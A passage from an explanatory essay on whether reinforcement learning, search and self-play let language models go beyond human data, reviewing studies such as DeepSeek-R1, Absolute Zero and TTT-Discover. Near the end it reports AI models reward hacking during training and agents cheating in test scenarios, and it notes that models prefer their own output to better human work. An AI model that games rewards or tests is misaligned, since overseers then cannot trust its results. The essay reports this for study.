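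His interviewer, François Chaubard, pressed him on whether human data limits what a model can discover. Chaubard argued that a model that had seen only bubble sort, a slow way to sort a list, would never arrive at merge sort, a much faster one, however long it thought. Brown agreed about that model, and said this is why pre-training needs very diverse data. If a model has any chance at all of finding merge sort, the improvement is easy to recognise because the list gets sorted sooner. A model with a better starting point wastes less time on hopeless attempts.

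Schrittwieser sides with Patel and Brown in preferring pre-training followed by RL, though the notes to the MAD Podcast do not include his reasons. The practical case for this is strong, because nobody has built a comparably general system by RL alone. Sutton's point about learning after training is harder to answer, since neither AlphaGo nor AlphaZero had to deal with a changing world.

### Where the two sides differ on the facts

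Some of this disagreement is about the distant future, but three parts can be tested now. One is whether search and self-play improve language models more than using the same amount of computing for ordinary RL or more attempts. Jang and Brown see obstacles to both search and self-play but rule out neither.

Critics also question whether RL gives a model abilities it lacked after pre-training or only makes it use existing ones more reliably. Schrittwieser's comparison with Move 37 holds only if RL produces new abilities. More reliable use of existing ones would still be valuable, but it would keep the model within what it had learned from people.

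The last question is whether gains from training on mathematics and code carry over to tasks that no computer can check. Brown sees Deep Research as a sign that models can do well on such tasks, while Douglas ties RL's success to clean feedback. If the gains are mostly limited to tasks a computer can check, RL could take language models past human level in mathematics and programming but improve them much less in history, management or law.

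## Evidence on search, self-play and new abilities

### Search and self-play in language models

DeepSeek tried both AlphaZero-style tree search and plain RL while developing R1, its first widely used reasoning model. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang et al., 2025) describes the results of each.

The plain version applied GRPO directly to a pre-trained model with 671 billion parameters. The model made 16 attempts at each problem and got a reward for a correct answer in the right format, with no worked solutions to imitate. Over 10,400 training steps, its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for strong school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

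For the tree search, the model split its answers into marked steps, and a value model guided MCTS from one step to the next. The team then trained both the policy and the value model on the solutions the search found. The method ran into the obstacles that Jang describes. The team had to cap the very large number of possible continuations at each point, and the search could then get stuck on mediocre lines of reasoning. The value model was also hard to train, so repeated rounds of search and training did not keep improving the model as they had in AlphaGo. Search did help when the model was answering questions with a value model trained beforehand.

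Guo and colleagues give no scores for the tree search, so it's unclear how far it fell short. They caution that their failure does not rule the method out. *DeepSearch* (2025) had more success with tree search inside RL training. Its model averaged 62.95% on mathematics benchmarks, a record for models with 1.5 billion parameters, and needed 5.7 times fewer GPU hours. This is good evidence that search can reduce the compute needed to train a small model in mathematics. R1 has over 400 times as many parameters, and the advantage may not hold at that size.

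Self-play has also worked on a small scale. In *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a single language model both sets programming problems and solves them. As setter, it writes a short program and an input, and a computer runs the program to get the output. As solver, it has to work out one missing piece: the output, an input that would produce the output, or the program itself. The solver's basic reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the solver's average success on a problem is r, the setter's basic reward is

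1 − r if r is between 0 and 1, and 0 if r is exactly 0 or 1

The setter therefore gets a reward of 0.75 for a problem that the solver gets right in two of eight attempts, and nothing for a problem that the solver never gets right. This removes part of Brown's objection, since the setter can't be rewarded for impossible problems. But it would still get 0.875 for a pointless problem that the solver gets right once in eight attempts.

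Zhao and colleagues started from versions of Qwen2.5-Coder, a family of open models from Alibaba. Average scores on standard coding and mathematics tests rose by 5.7 points for the 3-billion-parameter model, 10.2 for the 7-billion model and 13.2 for the 14-billion model. The 7-billion model scored 50.4, while the best comparable model, which had trained on 57,000 problems chosen by people, scored 48.6.

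The self-taught model compares less well in mathematics alone, where it scored 39.1 and the best model trained on human-chosen problems scored 45.8. On Meta's Llama 3.1, human-chosen problems also did slightly better overall, raising the score by 4.5 points, while self-play raised it by 3.2. Self-play thus replaced the human problem sets with little loss in performance, which matters if good problems run short. It did not produce a lead like AlphaGo Zero's over programs trained on human games, and all the models still started from pre-training on human text.

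TTT-Discover, a form of test-time RL, is the closest recent method to AlphaZero's combination of search and learning. In *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026) used it to train OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b on one hard problem at a time. Each run makes 50 updates, with 512 attempts per update, and costs about $500.

An attempt usually begins from an earlier solution s, which the program picks by the highest total of

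Q(s) + c · P(s) · √(1 + T) / (1 + n(s))

Q(s) is the best reward of any solution made from s, and P(s) is larger for solutions that rank higher. The count n(s) is how often the program has built on s or its descendants, T is the total number of such expansions, and c sets the weight of exploration. This is nearly AlphaZero's rule, but it uses the best result instead of the average because only one excellent solution is needed. The program also avoids Jang's problem with visit counts because it stores whole solutions and can return to them without generating the same text again.

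The method beat the best human entry in a competition to write a fast GPU kernel, a small program that runs on a graphics chip. Its kernel took 1,161 microseconds on Nvidia's H100 chip, against 1,371 for the human one. To see where the gain came from, Yuksekgonul and colleagues removed parts of the method and timed the best kernel from each version themselves:

| Model keeps training | Starting point of each attempt | Best time (microseconds) |
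|---|---|---|
| Yes | Earlier solution, AlphaZero-style rule | 1,203 |
| Yes | Earlier solution, much simpler rule | 1,329 |
| No | Earlier solution, AlphaZero-style rule | 2,061 |
| Yes | From scratch | 5,274 |
| No | From scratch | 5,352 |

Training made almost no difference when every attempt started from scratch. When attempts could build on earlier solutions, training cut the time from 2,061 to 1,203. Search and learning therefore helped most when combined, much as they did in AlphaZero. The exact search rule mattered less, since a much simpler rule did almost as well.

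This is the best direct evidence here for the transfer of search, but it comes from single runs on one problem. TTT-Discover had mixed results on other problems. It improved a bound in a mathematical problem that Paul Erdős posed in 1955, from 0.380924 to 0.380876, but it failed to beat the best known result on another mathematical inequality and had no significant lead over the best human in a second kernel competition. It also needs a graded score, such as a running time, to compare imperfect solutions. A check that only accepts or rejects, such as Lean's check of a proof, doesn't provide one.

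### New abilities or more reliable ones

Researchers usually study this question with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If a model has probability p of solving a problem in one attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in k independent attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model has a 2% chance (p) of solving a problem on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in 256 independent attempts (k) is 1 − 0.98^256, or about 99%. A model that fails on nearly every attempt can therefore score almost perfectly when k is large.

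Suppose a base model, which has had pre-training but no RL, has a 2% chance of solving each of two problems in one attempt. Its pass@1 is 2% and its pass@256 is 99%. If RL raises its chance on one problem to 60% and lowers its chance on the other to zero, pass@1 rises to 30% but pass@256 falls to 50%. The trained model is far more useful to someone who wants one answer, but it can solve fewer problems.

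Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems with images. In one experiment they trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others:

| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
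| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

In repeated attempts at the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, another trained Qwen model solved 19, and the base model solved the same 19 plus four more. Lucky guesses could inflate the base model's score, so Yue and colleagues read its reasoning on the hardest problems and found at least one sound solution for most of those it solved. The same trend appeared in programming, where guessing code that passes every test is nearly impossible.

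The proposed explanation is that RL only rewards answers the model already produces, and answers far from its pre-training are usually nonsense. Distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's solutions, did raise the whole pass@k curve, because the stronger model supplied new methods.

This is a serious problem for the comparison with Move 37, but it may reflect how the models were trained more than a limit of RL. The loss at large k started small and grew during training. In a comparison of six RL algorithms, three matched or slightly exceeded the base model's 69.1% on the same test. More attempts per problem during training also improved results at large k.

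By contrast, *ProRL* (Liu and colleagues, 2025) argues that prolonged RL lets a model solve some problems that the base model could not solve even with extensive sampling. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, tested the idea in an artificial language where they knew everything the model had seen. Its rules shorten strings of letters. For example, if one rule turns "ae" into "c" and another turns "bc" into "a", then "bae" becomes "bc" and then "a". Pre-training covered single steps. In RL, the model had to reduce a long string to one letter within 256 tokens, and the reward depended only on the final letter and the format.

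The harder problems could not be solved one step at a time within the limit. On the two hardest levels, the base model solved none of 32 problems in 1,024 attempts each. After RL, it could reliably solve such problems within 16 attempts, although it had trained only on easier levels. It had learned to combine steps, for example by turning "bae" straight into "a", and reused these shortcuts on new problems. A Qwen model with 4 billion parameters showed a similar gain when simplifying logical circuits.

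The experiment shows that RL can produce a method that the base model had practically no chance of finding. It also answers part of Karpathy's objection about scarce rewards, because the model learned shortcuts on easier problems that it needed for harder ones. But the model already knew every rule, and much of the difficulty came from the token limit. Combining known steps is a real ability, but a more modest one than finding a new idea.

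Chess allows a closer comparison with AlphaZero. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained language models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games. They taught the models to write out several continuations before choosing a move, then trained them on puzzles with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm. The share of puzzles solved in a single attempt (pass@1) improved throughout, but the share solved at least once in 16 attempts (pass@16) stayed nearly flat in the larger models and sometimes fell.

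Results on individual positions showed why. On easy puzzles, RL mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already favoured. On hard ones, it more often raised a correct move from a probability below 5% into the model's top three, but it also more often strengthened a wrong move that the model already favoured. Both sides of the debate are therefore partly right. However, the 5% threshold is generous, because a move just below it appears about once in 20 attempts and is far easier to find than Move 37 was.

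The chess models also partially test Patel's suggestion that reasoning in text is already a kind of search. After RL, their reasoning covered more and better alternatives, but they did not look further ahead and still did poorly on lines of more than five moves. The study does support Schrittwieser's preference for pre-training followed by RL. Models with better pre-training scored higher after the same amount of RL, and those that had seen more games improved faster.

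The training recipe can also affect whether RL improves pass@k at larger k. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) tested models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. RL after fine-tuning on worked solutions raised pass@1 but lowered pass@32, while RL applied directly to a pre-training checkpoint raised both. Skipping fine-tuning can't fully explain the improvement, because Yue and colleagues skipped it in mathematics and still saw losses at larger k. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) raised both pass@1 and pass@256 for three families of models by giving them a teacher's guidance on problems at the edge of their ability, so its gains came partly from the teacher and partly from RL.

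AI models contributed to new mathematical discoveries in 2026. In May, an internal OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to The Decoder (2026) in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...*. By July, a counterexample found with Anthropic's model Fable had shown that the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing claim in algebra, is false in three or more dimensions. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, the mathematician Terence Tao (2026) noted that the counterexample is very quick to verify and highly unlikely to be found by brute force.

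Language models can therefore find results that people had not found, at least where a proof or counterexample can be checked. It is much harder to tell which part of their training made this possible, because the published facts about these two results do not include a comparison with the same models before RL or an account of how much search and self-play contributed. New results can also come from sampling alone. On Erdős's 1955 problem, 25,600 separate attempts by gpt-oss-120b, with no further training, reached a bound of 0.380906, which also beat the previous record.

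### Tasks without a reliable checker

R1's training gives a direct view of what RL on checkable problems does for other tasks, because Guo and colleagues tested the model at several stages. AlpacaEval 2.0 and ArenaHard use a language model to judge answers to open-ended requests:

| Stage of R1 | AIME 2024 | AlpacaEval 2.0 | ArenaHard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL on reasoning | 59.0 | 50.1 | 77.0 |
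| After RL on reasoning | 74.0 | 55.8 | 73.2 |
| Before the final RL stage | 78.1 | 62.1 | 75.6 |
| After the final RL stage | 79.8 | 87.6 | 92.3 |

RL on reasoning raised the mathematics score by 15 points but had little consistent effect on the open-ended tests. Scores on those tests rose sharply only in the final stage, which added rewards from a model that scored how helpful an answer was. RL can evidently improve open-ended answers, but here it needed a reward for helpfulness.

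The team used that reward only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because longer training on it led to reward hacking. Some of the gains may also come from reward hacking. The scorer was trained on comparisons that another DeepSeek model made using ArenaHard's prompt format, so the training and the test rewarded similar things.

Rubrics should help where their criteria are specific. Guo and colleagues found that a language model can reliably check a short answer against a known one, but that this works less well for long pieces of writing. A rubric for a history essay can require the right dates, which are easy to check, but whether the essay's argument is original still depends on the grader's judgement.

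Even an exact score can fail to measure what researchers care about. TTT-Discover improved a method for removing noise from measurements of gene activity, raising the method's benchmark score from 0.64 to 0.71. The biologist Eric Sun, who reviewed the result for Yuksekgonul and colleagues, warned that better scores on such tests may not lead to new biological insight.

Evidence from everyday work is mixed. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI estimated that its agents completed 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success ranged from 25% for writing code that serves models to 79% for monitoring training runs. The availability of automatic checks does not fully explain that range, since programmers can automatically test much of the code that serves models.

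Epoch AI, a research group, had people grade six recent models on tasks from its own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026) reported that no model met the standard Epoch expects of employees on any task. Against that standard, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmarks. The models tended to reuse existing ideas and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work, which is a bad sign for training that uses models as graders.

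Reward hacking remains a problem in agents, though some developers control it much better than others. The security company Gray Swan tested agents in 25 scenarios for its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (December 2026) and found cheating in 0.8% of runs by GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% by Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% by Grok 4.7 and 62.8% by Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The low rates show that a capable agent need not cheat often, at least in situations where testers know what to look for. The tests didn't measure how much of the cheating RL caused.
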